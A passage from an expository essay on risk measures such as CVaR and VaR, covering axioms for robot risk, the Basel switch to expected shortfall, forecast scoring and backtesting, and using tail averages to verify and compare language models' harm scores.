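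The agency could demand the mean cost, but Majumdar and Pavone question whether a passenger would be happy to hear that the car does not crash on average. In the earlier 20 runs, a deposit equal to the mean of 1 would be too small for three runs, including the one that lost 12. The agency could instead demand the worst possible cost, but a car whose only goal is to avoid crashing would never leave the garage. Majumdar and Pavone consider the mean reasonable when costs have no long tail, and the worst case sometimes suitable for low-level tasks such as keeping a vehicle on its planned path. For many other applications, they want something in between.

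### Six conditions on the deposit

Majumdar and Pavone propose six axioms that any sensible deposit rule should satisfy.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If one robot costs at least as much as another in every outcome, its deposit is at least as large. |
| Translation invariance | Adding a certain cost of c raises the deposit by c. |
| Positive homogeneity | Multiplying every cost by some factor multiplies the deposit by the same factor. |
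| Subadditivity | The deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits. |
| Comonotone additivity | If two robots' costs always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum. |
| Law invariance | Robots with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit. |

In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four properties for measures of financial risk: monotonicity, translation invariance, positive homogeneity and subadditivity. A measure that has all four is called coherent. Majumdar and Pavone add comonotone additivity and law invariance, which were also familiar in finance.

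Subadditivity is the condition that VaR fails. Suppose two delivery robots each have a 4% chance of a crash that costs 100, and their crashes are independent. At α = 0.95, VaR is 0 for each robot, so an agency using VaR would ask for no deposit on either. The chance that at least one crashes is 7.84%, so VaR for the pair is 100. CVaR is 80 for each robot and 103.2 for the pair, below the sum of 160. If the robots run the same faulty software and always crash together, CVaR for the pair is 160, as comonotone additivity requires.

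CVaR passes both tests because, as described earlier, it is the highest mean cost an adversary can produce by reweighting the outcomes. For two robots together, the adversary has to choose one set of weights, so the combined CVaR can't exceed the sum of the separate CVaRs, for which the adversary can choose the worst weights for each robot. When the two robots' costs rise and fall together, the same weights are worst for both, and the combined CVaR equals that sum.

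Positive homogeneity has a weaker justification. Majumdar and Pavone defend it as a change of units, and a deposit expressed in cents should be 100 times the same deposit expressed in dollars. But the axiom also applies to a robot whose costs are actually 100 times larger. An owner who can easily pay for a dented bumper may go bankrupt over a hospital bill 100 times as large, so an agency could reasonably want more than 100 times the deposit.

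Several popular risk measures fail at least one condition, including standard semi-deviation and entropic risk. Standard semi-deviation is the mean loss plus a penalty for losses above the mean. Entropic risk takes the mean of an exponential function of the loss, then converts the result back into money with a logarithm.

| Measure | Axioms it fails |
|---|---|
| Mean, worst case, CVaR | None |
| VaR | Subadditivity |
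| Standard semi-deviation | Comonotone additivity |
| Entropic risk | Positive homogeneity, subadditivity, comonotone additivity |
| Mean plus variance | Monotonicity, positive homogeneity, subadditivity, comonotone additivity |

Mean plus variance is translation invariant as well as law invariant, because adding a fixed cost raises the mean by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged. Majumdar and Pavone say it satisfies only law invariance.

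The mean and the worst case both satisfy all six axioms, so the axioms don't rule out either one. The argument for rejecting them depends entirely on the passenger and garage examples.

### Two measures that choose the wrong robot

Mean plus variance is a common measure of risk in robotics, but Majumdar and Pavone show that it can favour the worse of two controllers. In their example, four disturbances are equally likely. One controller loses 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on the disturbance, and the other loses 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first is never worse and is sometimes better, yet its score is 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75, while the other's is 2.75 + 0.6875, or about 3.44. A robot that minimises this score would pick the second controller, because lowering the smallest loss from 2 to 1 reduces the mean by 0.25 but increases the variance by 0.5625.

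The mistake depends on the unit of currency. If the agency uses a unit worth four times as much, the scores become 0.70 and 0.73, and the better controller ranks first. The larger unit divides the mean by 4 but the variance by 16, so the score is not positively homogeneous.

CVaR never ranks the better controller below the other, but the two have equal CVaRs at every α of 0.25 or more, because the smallest loss is then outside the tail. Monotonicity permits such ties. An agency that used only CVaR at 0.95 would have no reason to prefer the better controller, so it would also need the mean.

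Their example against VaR uses three outcomes:

| Probability | Robot A's loss | Robot B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1.99 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 10,000,000,000 |

With a tail share of 30%, or α = 0.7, VaR is 2 for A and 1.99 for B. An agency minimising VaR would certify B, which has a one-in-five chance of losing ten billion. The worst 30% consists of the whole third row and a quarter of the second, so

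$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.7}(A) = \frac{0.2 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 2}{0.3} \approx 2.67, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_{0.7}(B) = \frac{0.2 \times 10^{10} + 0.1 \times 1.99}{0.3} \approx 6.67 \times 10^{9}$$

CVaR and the mean both reverse the choice made under VaR. The mean is 1.8 for A and about two billion for B. The example is a good reason to abandon VaR, but it gives an evaluator who already uses the mean no reason to switch to CVaR.

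### Every acceptable measure is a mixture of CVaRs

CVaR has a special place among the measures that pass. A measure satisfies all six axioms exactly when it is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels:

$$\rho(L) = \int_0^1 \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)\,\nu(d\alpha)$$

Here ν assigns the weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. An agency could give half the weight to the mean, which is CVaR at level 0, and half to CVaR at 0.9. For the 20 runs, the deposit would then be (1 + 8.5)/2 = 4.75. This mixture also breaks the tie between the two controllers, giving 3.25 for the better one and 3.375 for the other.

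Finance has a second name for the same class, spectral risk measures, which comes from writing the mixture as a weighted average of quantiles:

$$\rho(L) = \int_0^1 \phi(u)\,\mathrm{VaR}_u\,du$$

The weighting function φ, or spectrum, is never negative, never falls as u rises, and has a total area of 1. For CVaR at level α, it is zero up to α and 1/(1 − α) from there on. Combining several such steps, each starting at a different level, gives a nondecreasing step function, and fine enough steps can approximate any spectrum. VaR has no such spectrum because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on the worse ones, which violates the condition that weights never fall as u rises.

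Majumdar and Pavone call the class distortion risk metrics. Other writers use "distortion" more broadly, to include measures that are not subadditive, such as VaR. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) avoids the confusion by calling measures that meet all six axioms "coherent distortion" measures.

Some mixtures have a simple interpretation. *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (2026), a study of robot navigation, uses the expected worst of N independent draws, with N = 2 in its experiments. For N = 2, this is a mixture of CVaRs with weight 2(1 − α) at level α. For the 20 runs, the expected worse of two draws is 1.89, compared with a mean of 1. Engineers who find the choice of a tail share arbitrary may find a number of draws easier to choose.

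The theorem does not specify the weights, so the agency has a great deal of freedom in choosing them. A mixture generally does not correspond to one fixed CVaR level, because the equivalent level depends on the tail of the losses, as van Beesten (2024) shows in *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures*. By that calculation, half the mean plus half of CVaR at 0.9 equals CVaR at 0.45 for losses spread uniformly from zero, 0.68 for exponential losses and 0.77 for Pareto losses with a tail index of 2.

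Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the weights from how people judge risk in each application. Other theorists have looked for axioms that single out CVaR. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) report in *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion* that Wang and Zitikis found such a set in 2021, but consider one of its axioms "arguably quite strong".

### Putting severity in the loss scale

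The most serious objection comes from expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. On this view, an agency that thinks a loss of 12 is more than twelve times as bad as a loss of 1 should build that into its scale. Once each number measures how bad the outcome is, the mean is enough. For instance, if the agency squares every loss, the mean rises to 8.7 for the uneven system of 20 runs and stays at 1 for the steady one, which separates them without a tail average. The passenger's complaint is then that the car company assigned too small a loss to a crash.

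Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 theorem shows that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms ranks gambles by the mean value of their outcomes on some scale. The axioms are completeness (any two gambles can be compared), transitivity, continuity and independence. Independence requires that if you prefer one gamble to another, you still prefer it after mixing both, in the same proportion, with a third gamble.

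CVaR violates independence, because mixing two options with the same third outcome in the same proportion can reverse their ranking. Suppose one option is a sure loss of 4 and the other is a gamble with an even chance of losing 0 or 6. At α = 0.5, CVaR is the average loss over the worst half of outcomes, which is 4 for the sure loss and 6 for the gamble, so the sure loss ranks better. If a fair coin then decides whether the chosen option goes ahead or the loss is 0, the CVaR of the sure loss stays at 4 while that of the gamble falls to 3, so the gamble ranks better.

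| Statistic | Sure 4 | 0 or 6 | Sure 4, after mixing | 0 or 6, after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean squared loss | 16 | 18 | 8 | 9 |
| CVaR at α = 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

The mean loss and the mean squared loss rank the two gambles differently, but mixing reverses only the CVaR ranking. Before mixing, the worst half of the risky gamble's outcomes are all losses of 6, so its CVaR is 6. After mixing, a loss of 6 has a probability of only 25% and the rest of the worst half is zeros, so its CVaR falls to 3. The sure loss of 4 still fills the worst half after mixing, so its CVaR stays at 4.

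Street (2009), in *On the Conditional Value-at-Risk Probability-dependent Utility Function*, explains why no single rescaling of losses can reproduce this pattern. For any one gamble, CVaR is the mean of a rescaled loss, in which the part above VaR is multiplied by 1/(1 − α). But VaR depends on the gamble, so the rescaling changes from one gamble to another. In the example, the sure loss of 4 has a VaR of 4 and counts as 4. After mixing, VaR is 0, and the same loss counts as 8.

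A dispatcher who follows CVaR can lose money by switching a robot's route and then switching it back. Suppose the coin decides whether the robot goes out, and the two gambles are routes it might take. Before the toss, the dispatcher would pay 0.5 to replace the sure route with the risky one, because that lowers the CVaR from 4 to 3.5. If the coin sends the robot out, the dispatcher would pay another 1 to switch back, because that lowers the CVaR from 6 to 5. The dispatcher has then paid 1.5 to end up with the original route, or 0.5 if the robot stays in. Economists call this a money pump, and the essay *On The Independence Axiom* presents it as the standard argument for obeying all four axioms, of which only independence is seriously in dispute. The reversal in preference is also a case of time inconsistency, a problem that recurs when systems learn over many steps.

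The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms conflict with the six axioms for robots in another way. Entropic risk ranks gambles as expected utility with an exponential scale does, so it satisfies independence, but it fails three of the six. Of the measures in the earlier table, only the mean of the original monetary loss satisfies both sets. Someone who wants a deposit above the mean has to give up at least one axiom from either set.

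### The case for keeping the tail average

Majumdar and Pavone answer the rescaling proposal with a practical objection. They warn that adjusting costs until the robot behaves cautiously can turn into "cost function hacking", and that careless adjustments can make the robot behave irrationally. Control engineers usually adjust costs exponentially, using a parameter θ that is hard to set. The resulting entropic risk is ln E[exp(θL)]/θ. For the 20 runs, it gives a deposit of 1.5 at θ = 0.1, 6.2 at θ = 0.5 and 9.0 at θ = 1. Smith and Chapman (2021), in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*, note that entropic risk is close to the mean plus a multiple of the variance when θ is small, but they find it harder to interpret outside that range. A tail share, by contrast, has a meaning that an agency can write into a rule and an owner can check.

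That is an advantage in regulation, but CVaR still needs a loss scale. The agency has to decide how large a loss an injury counts as before it can average the worst 5% of outcomes, and it also has to choose the tail share, here 5%. Smith and Chapman give an example in which a setting that minimises CVaR at one tail share does not minimise it at any other. A manufacturer could therefore choose a tail share that favours its robot as easily as it could choose a favourable loss scale.

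A better defence of CVaR is that, in its adversary form, it allows for an agency's doubts about the probabilities in its test data, which changing the loss scale does not. This also explains the reversal. At α = 0.5, the adversary can multiply probabilities by up to 2. That makes the loss of 6 certain in the original gamble, but raises its probability only to one half after mixing. With the sure loss, the adversary can rig the coin so that the robot always goes out. If the agency trusts the coin and doubts only the route, it should calculate CVaR for the route alone and average over the coin. This gives 2 for the sure loss and 3 for the gamble, which keeps the original order.

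Another reply is that spectral measures obey their own independence axiom. They arise in economist Menahem Yaari's dual theory of choice, which mixes amounts instead of probabilities, as *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* (2014) explains. If an insurer pays half of every loss in the example, the sure loss becomes 2 and the risky one becomes 0 or 3. Their CVaRs are 2 and 3, so the order stays the same. The dual theory keeps preferences stable when losses are shared like this, while expected utility keeps them stable when a coin toss decides whether the loss is faced at all. A robot that goes out only on some days is in the second situation, so the dual axiom doesn't guarantee that its dispatcher's preferences will stay stable.

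Majumdar and Pavone also appeal to psychology. In experiments, people avoid gambles with unknown probabilities, contrary to expected utility theory, and models of this aversion are closely related to the measures they recommend. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, found some support in the choices of 792 people who had to learn which options were likely to give a reward. A model based on CVaR fitted slightly better on average than one based on the mean, though it fitted better for only 40% of participants. The model applied CVaR to uncertainty about the reward probabilities themselves. Because the rewards were all-or-nothing, rescaling them could not have produced the same caution.

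People's departures from expected utility are a weak basis for a safety rule, however. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) tested all the theory's axioms together and measured how far each person departed from them. For the vast majority, departures from independence were small compared with departures from consistent ordering or monotonicity. People sometimes violate monotonicity by choosing an option that is worse in every outcome, but nobody proposes that a robot should choose its route that way.

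### Where the axioms fit robots badly

Majumdar and Pavone doubt that subadditivity and comonotone additivity belong in every application. Two delivery robots can work separately, so an agency can compare their joint deposit with the sum of two separate ones. But they also imagine a humanoid robot with one cost for tilting its torso and another for looking away from its target. The humanoid can't move its torso on one occasion and its gaze on another, so it's unclear what the sum of the separate risks would mean. Majumdar and Pavone leave open whether designers should drop or replace the two axioms for such low-level control, but say the other four should arguably apply to any robot.

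Later work in robotics has adopted the list selectively. *Robust Motion Planning in the Presence of Estimation Uncertainty* (2021) lists the same properties and repeats the warnings about VaR and mean plus variance. Eom and Ersal (2026) adopt all six axioms in *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* and build a controller for vehicles that must avoid obstacles. The controller uses past prediction errors to decide how much room to leave around an obstacle, so that a chosen spectral measure stays below a limit. It was safer than a standard risk-aware controller in simulations where the assumed error distribution was wrong.

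In *Risk-Aware Robotics*, a survey that draws on Majumdar and Pavone's paper, Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024) emphasise only the four coherence axioms. They consider VaR's failure of subadditivity a limitation when a designer must assess several risks jointly, but still see VaR as useful for other tasks. The results about comparing vehicle paths in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) require only monotonicity, so they also hold for VaR. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026), which studies teams of decision-makers, notes that risk-aware behaviour does not require coherence at all.

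Comonotone additivity has also drawn criticism within finance, and one objection applies to the imaginary agency. Suppose a robot loses 8 on 5% of days and earns 8 on all the others. At α = 0.9, the tail is half losses and half earnings, so CVaR is 0 and the agency asks for no deposit. If the owner has already spent the earnings, nobody can pay for the bad day. The agency could count every gain as zero, which raises CVaR to 4. But Santos, Righi and Horta (2022), in *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures*, prove that a monotone measure that ignores gains entirely can't be comonotone additive unless it is always zero. Ignoring gains also conflicts with translation invariance. If the robot incurs an extra cost of 1 every day, the deposit rises only from 4 to 4.5, because the earnings cover the cost on good days.

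## Bank capital: the switch from a quantile to a tail average

Banks already have to make a version of the deposit that Majumdar and Pavone imagined for robots. Regulators make them hold capital, which is money to absorb losses if the assets they trade fall in value. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where supervisors from the major economies agree on common standards, introduced this requirement in 1996 and let banks calculate it with their own models, which had to estimate VaR at the 99% level over ten days. The Committee has since replaced VaR with CVaR, which it calls expected shortfall, at the 97.5% level. The change set off a long dispute about how a supervisor can check a reported tail average.

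### Why the Committee gave up VaR

The capital that banks held against trading losses proved too small in the financial crisis of 2007–09. The Basel Committee responded in July 2009 by adding a second VaR, calculated from a period of market stress. Its *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) lists the faults that remained. Both VaRs ignored losses with a probability below 1%, which gave banks a reason to hold positions that were safe in normal conditions but dangerous in rare ones.

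Suppose a trading desk sells insurance against an event that has a 0.8% chance of happening and would cost the desk 1,000. Ignoring the premium, the desk's VaR at 99% is zero, even if it sells a hundred times as much. Its CVaR at 97.5% is 0.008 × 1,000 / 0.025 = 320, and this grows in proportion to the amount sold.

The Committee proposed the switch in May 2012, settled on the 97.5% level in October 2013, and published the standard in January 2016. It revised the standard in January 2019 after banks struggled to implement other parts of it. The start date slipped from 2019 to 2022 and then to January 2023.

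The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires a bank to calculate CVaR every day, for the whole bank and for each desk that uses its own model. The bank bases the calculation on the 12 months that would have been worst for its current portfolio, searching back to at least 2007. It allows 10 to 120 days to exit a position, depending on how easily the asset sells.

The Committee also limits how much a bank can lower its capital requirement through diversification. The bank calculates CVaR for everything together, then adds up separate CVaRs for interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit spreads, and averages the two totals. If the separate figures add up to 140 and the combined figure is 100, the requirement is based on 120. Because CVaR is subadditive, the combined figure never exceeds the sum of the separate ones, but its size depends on estimated correlations,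 and the diversification that banks had counted on disappeared in the crisis. Banks still use VaR in one part of the calculation, the separate model for losses when a borrower defaults.

### Where adoption stands

The Committee cannot make law, so each jurisdiction has to write the standard into its own rules. The European Union was still revising its version in December 2026. The European Commission planned permanent changes to its rules under the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), the project that produced the standard, to keep a level playing field with the US (Wilkes, 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*). Temporary relief granted in June had done little to encourage European banks to use their own models, according to Bautzer (2026) in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*. On 3 December, Wilkes (2026) expected the Commission to drop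 a discount for banks that use the regulator's standard formula (*EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*).

US regulators proposed the switch to CVaR in July 2023. In July 2025, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority proposed starting most of the new market risk rules in January 2027 and the rules on banks' own models in January 2028.

Even full adoption may leave few desks calculating CVaR. Wilkes (2026) reported in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* that risk managers expected a US-inspired reform to raise the use of internal models only slightly. Desks without internal models use the standard formula, which multiplies a position's sensitivity to market prices by fixed weights. CVaR affects them only indirectly, because the Committee used it to set those weights.

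### Why 97.5%

Switching from VaR to CVaR at the same 99% level would have raised the capital requirement for every bank. For normally distributed losses, CVaR at 99% is 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, while VaR is 2.33, a difference of 15%. The Basel Committee therefore lowered the level to 97.5% in its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), expecting CVaR at that level to capture broadly the same amount of risk as VaR at 99%.

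For normal losses the match is almost exact. The 97.5% quantile is 1.960 standard deviations above the mean, and the height of the normal density there is 0.0584, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.975} = \frac{0.0584}{0.025} \approx 2.34, \qquad \mathrm{VaR}_{0.99} \approx 2.33$$

The two numbers move apart as the tail gets heavier:

| Losses | VaR at 0.99 | CVaR at 0.975 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 2 | 1.98 | 1.975 | −0.3% |
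| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 2.33 | 2.34 | +0.5% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 4.61 | 4.69 | +1.8% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 4.54 | 5.04 | +11% |
| Pareto, mean 1, tail index 2 | 5.00 | 6.32 | +26% |

Switching from VaR at 99% to CVaR at 97.5% barely changes the capital required of a bank with normally distributed losses, but raises it for a bank with heavy-tailed losses. Real share prices show a mild version of this effect. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (Kou and Peng, 2014) fitted two models to the daily returns of the S&P 500 index from 1980 to 2012 and forecast the next day's loss on a $1 million portfolio. With normal shocks, VaR at 99% was $20,483 and CVaR at 97.5% was $20,586. With heavier-tailed Student-t shocks, the figures were $22,011 and $22,690, a gap of 3%.

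The Committee also justified the 97.5% level by saying that it generally gives more stable results and is often less sensitive to extreme outliers. CVaR at 97.5% is less sensitive to outliers than CVaR at 99%, but more sensitive than a VaR read straight from the data. In a year of 250 equally weighted trading days, CVaR at 97.5% gives the largest loss 16% of the weight, while CVaR at 99% would give it 40%. VaR at 99% is the third-largest loss, so the sizes of the two larger losses don't affect it.

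### Scoring a forecast

A supervisor never sees a bank's true loss distribution, so it has to judge the bank's forecasts from a long record of daily forecasts, each paired with one loss. This is easy for some statistics. If the penalty is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, the forecast with the lowest average penalty is the mean. For VaR at 0.9, the penalty is 0.9 for each unit by which the loss exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. A statistic is elicitable if some such penalty, called a scoring rule, is lowest on average only when the forecaster reports the true value.

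CVaR is not elicitable, as Weber showed in 2006 and Gneiting in 2011, because of how it behaves when two distributions are mixed. Suppose a bank has two kinds of trading day. On a steady day it loses exactly 4. On a jumpy day it has a 1.25% chance of losing 8 and otherwise loses nothing. CVaR at 97.5% is 4 on both, because the worst 2.5% of outcomes on a jumpy day are half losses of 8 and half zeros.

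Now let a coin decide which kind of day tomorrow will be. If a scoring rule rewarded true reports of CVaR, 4 would be the best forecast for a steady day and also for a jumpy one. It would then have to be the best forecast for the coin toss too, since the expected penalty is just the average of the two. But the true CVaR of the mixture is 5:

$$\frac{0.00625 \times 8 + 0.01875 \times 4}{0.025} = 5$$

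No scoring rule can work for CVaR because it lacks convex level sets, meaning that two distributions can have the same CVaR while their mixture has a different one. Means and quantiles do not have this problem. The same sensitivity to mixing led the robot dispatcher to pay to switch routes and then pay to switch back.

Gneiting's result rules out ranking forecasters by a score that depends only on their CVaR forecasts and the losses that followed. It does not stop anyone from calculating CVaR. Supervisors can also still test whether a model is correct, as Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) point out in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*. Such a test needs only a statistic whose behaviour is known when the model is correct.

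### Reporting VaR and CVaR together

The ranking problem also has a solution. Fissler and Ziegel proved that VaR and CVaR are jointly elicitable, so a supervisor can score forecasters who report both. There is a whole family of suitable rules. A simple one, for positive CVaRs, is

$$S(v,e,L) = \ln e + \frac{1}{e}\left(v + \frac{\max(L-v,\,0)}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

where v is the reported VaR, e is the reported CVaR and L is the loss that follows. The expression in brackets is the reserve formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev minimised to obtain CVaR. Call its average m. For a given v, the average score is lowest when e equals m, and it then equals ln m + 1. The forecaster therefore wants m to be as small as possible, which happens when v is the true VaR, and at that point m is the true CVaR.

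For the 20 runs at α = 0.9, reporting the true VaR of 2 and the true CVaR of 8.5 gives an average score of 3.14. Understating CVaR as 5 raises the score to 3.31, and reporting a VaR of 0 with the correct CVaR raises it to 3.32.

Fissler and colleagues use joint scores to compare a bank's model with a standard one chosen by the regulator. Ordinarily, a bank keeps its model unless the regulator can show that it is wrong. They suggest a stricter test that reverses the burden of proof, so that the bank has to show that its model beats the standard one, much as a drug company has to show that a new medicine works.

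They simulated years of 250 trading days in which the average return shifted daily. When the bank's model tracked the shifts and the standard model didn't, the bank's model passed ordinary and comparative tests in 87% to 94% of the simulated years. When only the standard model tracked the shifts, the bank's model still tended to pass the ordinary tests, because it predicted the right frequency of large losses over the year, but comparing it with the standard model exposed its weakness.

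Kou and Peng object that a joint score can favour the wrong bank. In their example, a bank reports the correct VaR but understates CVaR, while the regulator's benchmark reports the correct CVaR but understates VaR in the same proportion. Under the rule that Fissler and colleagues used, the bank scores better than the benchmark even if it understates CVaR by as much as 45%. Kou and Peng also find that the rule becomes almost insensitive to CVaR when a bank's losses are 15 times larger, which would make it easier for big banks to under-report.

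Both problems depend heavily on the choice of rule. With the logarithmic rule above and a 30% understatement, the bank scores 0.89 and the benchmark 0.85, so the CVaR that isn't understated ranks first. Multiplying every loss and forecast by 15 adds the same constant to both scores, so the ranking doesn't change. Kou and Peng are still right that a joint score mixes two kinds of error, and a bad enough VaR can give a forecaster with a good CVaR a poor score. A regulator can avoid this by making the forecasters use the same VaR, so that the score ranks only their CVaRs.

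### What supervisors actually check

The Basel Committee avoided the argument by using CVaR to set capital and VaR to check the models. Under its *Internal models approach*, a bank backtests its model, comparing past forecasts with actual results, by counting the days in a year on which its loss exceeded its one-day VaR at 99%. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 such days out of 250. A bank with up to four is in the green zone, where its capital multiplier is 1.5. Five to nine raise the multiplier to between 1.70 and 1.92. With ten or more, the multiplier rises to 2 or the bank loses permission to use the model. Even an accurate model has about an 11% chance of leaving the green zone, assuming the days are independent.

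For individual desks, exceptions are counted at 97.5% as well as at 99%. A desk must switch to the standard formula if it has more than 30 exceptions at 97.5% or more than 12 at 99%.

Counting exceptions does not check the size of losses beyond the 99% level, which make up two-fifths of the tail that CVaR averages. If those losses are on average 10 larger than the model predicts, true CVaR is 4 higher than the reported figure, but the expected number of exceptions is the same. The insurance-selling desk could therefore understate the cost of a disaster and still pass the test.

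In 2014 Acerbi and Székely proposed three tests that do use the size of the losses. One divides the loss on each day when VaR was exceeded by the CVaR reported for that day, adds up the results, and divides the total by the expected number of such days. The answer should be close to 1. If a bank reports a CVaR of 10 every day and its losses on the days when VaR was exceeded add up to 100, the result over 250 days at 97.5% is 100/(10 × 6.25) = 1.6, which suggests that the reported CVaR is too low. The supervisor has to simulate losses from the bank's own model to find out how often chance alone would produce 1.6.

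Kou and Peng call these tests indirect because they test the model of the whole tail, and a failure doesn't prove that the CVaR itself is wrong. That description is fair, but a supervisor who finds that a bank's tail model is wrong has good reason to distrust the bank's CVaR.

Another approach is to check VaR at several levels. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, propose checking four quantiles in place of CVaR. For CVaR at 97.5%, these are the 97.5%, 98.125%, 98.75% and 99.375% quantiles. Kratz, Lok and McNeil later turned this into a multinomial test, which compares the number of losses in each band with the number expected. The test uses familiar VaR methods and can detect a tail with the wrong shape. However, each of the top four bands should contain only about 1.6 days a year, and the test ignores how far a loss lies beyond the highest quantile.

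### The median of the tail

Kou and Peng would rather change the measure to median shortfall, which is the median loss in the tail instead of the mean. Half of the tail lies beyond its median, so median shortfall at 97.5% is VaR at 98.75%. It is elicitable, and supervisors can check it by counting exceptions. Kou and Peng also prove that the mean and VaR are the only elicitable measures that satisfy a set of axioms from decision theory, including monotonicity and a weakened form of independence.

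Their other argument is that a capital rule should be robust. Extreme losses are rare, so analysts can easily disagree about them, and the rule should not depend too much on who is right. In the S&P 500 example, replacing normal shocks with Student-t ones raised CVaR at 97.5% by $2,104 but median shortfall by only $1,111.

This comparison shows that CVaR is more sensitive, but not that it is less accurate. If the heavier tail is real, CVaR should increase more. Emmer and colleagues similarly argue that very large losses in finance and insurance are facts rather than measurement errors, and that insurers may well record large claims more accurately than small ones. They prefer to define robustness in terms of small errors throughout the data, and CVaR is also robust by that definition.

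In the 20 runs, median shortfall at α = 0.9 is 5, because the definition takes the smaller of the two losses in the tail. If the worst run lost 1,200 instead of 12, CVaR would rise sharply but median shortfall would still be 5. The desk that sells insurance against an event with a 0.8% chance would have a median shortfall of zero at 97.5%, so the incentive that led the Committee to abandon VaR would return. Median shortfall at 98% is exactly the Committee's old measure, 99% VaR.

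Kou and Peng reply that CVaR can also miss a disaster. If a loss grows as it becomes rarer, the tail average can stay the same, as with the earlier pair of systems that failed in 4% and 1% of runs. This is a reason to look at more than one level. But CVaR at least rises when a loss grows and its probability stays the same.

Expectiles are both coherent and elicitable. An expectile is the number at which the average overshoot, multiplied by a chosen weight, equals the average shortfall. With a weight of nine, the expectile of the 20 runs is 4.33. Unlike CVaR, an expectile depends on how good the good outcomes are and is not comonotone additive. Emmer and colleagues see too little evidence to replace CVaR with expectiles for every purpose.

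### Checking an AI developer's figure

A bank issues a new forecast every day for a portfolio that keeps changing, and nobody can run the same day again. When an AI developer publishes a tail average, an evaluator who has the developer's model, prompts and grading method can repeat the test and calculate CVaR directly, so elicitability doesn't matter. It would matter if several evaluators forecast how much harm a system will cause in use and someone later had to decide whose forecasts were best. The evaluators would then need to have reported VaR along with CVaR.

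Publishing both numbers also lets a verifier check them against new data. Suppose a developer reports a VaR of 0.1 and a CVaR of 0.3 at α = 0.95 for a chatbot's harm scores. A verifier grades a fresh sample of conversations and finds that scores exceed 0.1 by an average of 0.0175, counting the excess as zero for scores below 0.1. The reserve formula then gives 0.1 + 0.0175/0.05 = 0.45, well above the reported 0.3, so either the developer has understated CVaR or the reported VaR is wrong. If the formula had given 0.3 or less, the verifier could have accepted the CVaR as high enough without trusting the VaR, because a wrong VaR can only raise the result. Like any estimate of a tail, this check is subject to sampling error.

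A bank's largest loss is money it actually lost, but a chatbot's highest harm score may come from a grader that misread a harmless answer. In that case, Kou and Peng's worry about robustness to a few extreme observations is justified. Median shortfall is a useful check, because a CVaR far above it means that a few scores dominate the average. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst 5% is only 50 answers, so a person can read them all and correct the scores before anyone relies on the average.

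## Ranking language models by the whole tail

A single tail average is enough to check one developer's figure, but it may not be enough to choose between two models, because which model is safer can depend on the level at which the tail is measured. Suppose model A has a loss of 2 on every run, while model B has a loss of 0 on 90% of runs and 10 on the rest.

| α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|
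| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 10 |

Model B has a lower mean than model A, 1 compared with 2. A's CVaR is 2 at every level, while B's is 1/(1 − α) until it reaches 10 at α = 0.9. The two curves cross at α = 0.5, so B is safer than A only when α is below 0.5.

To choose between A and B, an evaluator has to decide how much weight to give the tail. The adversary form of CVaR helps with this decision. At α = 0.5, the adversary can double any probability, which raises B's failure rate from 10% to 20% and its mean loss to 2, the same as A's. So A is better if B's failures could be more than twice as common in use as in the test. B is better if the evaluator trusts the test and thinks a loss of 10 is only five times as bad as a loss of 2.

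### When every cautious evaluator agrees

One system dominates another in the second order if its CVaR is no higher at every level α, so ranking the two doesn't require choosing a level. First-order dominance is stricter because it requires VaR to be no higher at every α. It implies second-order dominance because CVaR is an average of VaRs.

The robot controller that lost 1, 2, 3 or 4 dominates in the first order over the one that lost 2, 2, 3 or 4, so anyone who prefers smaller losses would choose it. The system that always loses 1 dominates the uneven system only in the second order, because the uneven system loses less in 80% of its 20 runs.

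Second-order dominance settles the matter for everyone who is risk-averse, meaning that each extra unit of loss is at least as bad as the one before. The simplest risk-averse scale ignores losses up to some threshold t and counts only the excess. Rearranging the reserve formula gives the average on that scale:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(L-t,\,0)] = \max_\alpha\,(1-\alpha)\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha - t)$$

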